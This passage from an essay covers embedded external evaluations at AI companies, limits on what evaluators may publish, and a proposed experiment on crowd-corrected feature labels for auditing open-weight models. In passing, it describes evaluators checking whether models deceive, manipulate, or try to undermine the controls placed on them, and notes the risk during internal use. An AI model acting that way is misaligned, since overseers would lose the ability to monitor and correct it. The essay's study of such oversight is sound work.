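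OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and sets rules on secure premises, conflicts of interest and publication. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They will not be examining features, although Transluce and Goodfire are known for interpretability.

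Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI, or about two person-years of work. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether training encourages this. Apollo had already argued, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that tests of a finished model come too late. A model may do its worst damage while the company is using it internally, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. A crowd labelling the features of a finished model would learn nothing about that internal use or the company's safeguards.

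Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

The other difficulty is publication. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic removed nothing. Under the newer terms, METR was free to publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because this evidence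 could help other developers to speed up.

The public therefore has to trust a few people about evidence it can't see. A crowd would be much harder to silence or bribe, but a company that won't let METR publish its evidence is very unlikely to show it to thousands of volunteers.

### Models that anyone can open

None of these restrictions applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their 56 models, along with the training data, the auditing agent and versions built on the smaller Qwen 3 14B. Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B is also public. Researchers could use these materials to test directly whether crowd labels help an audit.

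An experiment could give one group of auditors the automated labels and another group the same labels after a crowd had corrected them. A third group could get labels shuffled at random between features, to test whether the labels matter at all. If the corrected labels raised the success rate from 35.5 to 50 per cent, the experiment would need about 180 audits in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

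AI agents could easily run that many audits. Finding enough human auditors is harder, because each person can look for a given behaviour only once. With 14 behaviours, comparing two groups would take at least 26 people who hadn't read the published list. Anthropic considered it nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results. An open call might find them, and the crowd would then be useful for auditing even if nobody wanted its labels.

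Lessons about method from auditing open models could carry over to closed ones, but the labels could not, since every model has its own features. The audits would still be worth doing because companies build open models into their own products. Contributors would need a private way to report faults. A developer can correct a closed model on its own servers but can't recall copies of an open one, so publishing a fault would help attackers as much as the people trying to guard against it.
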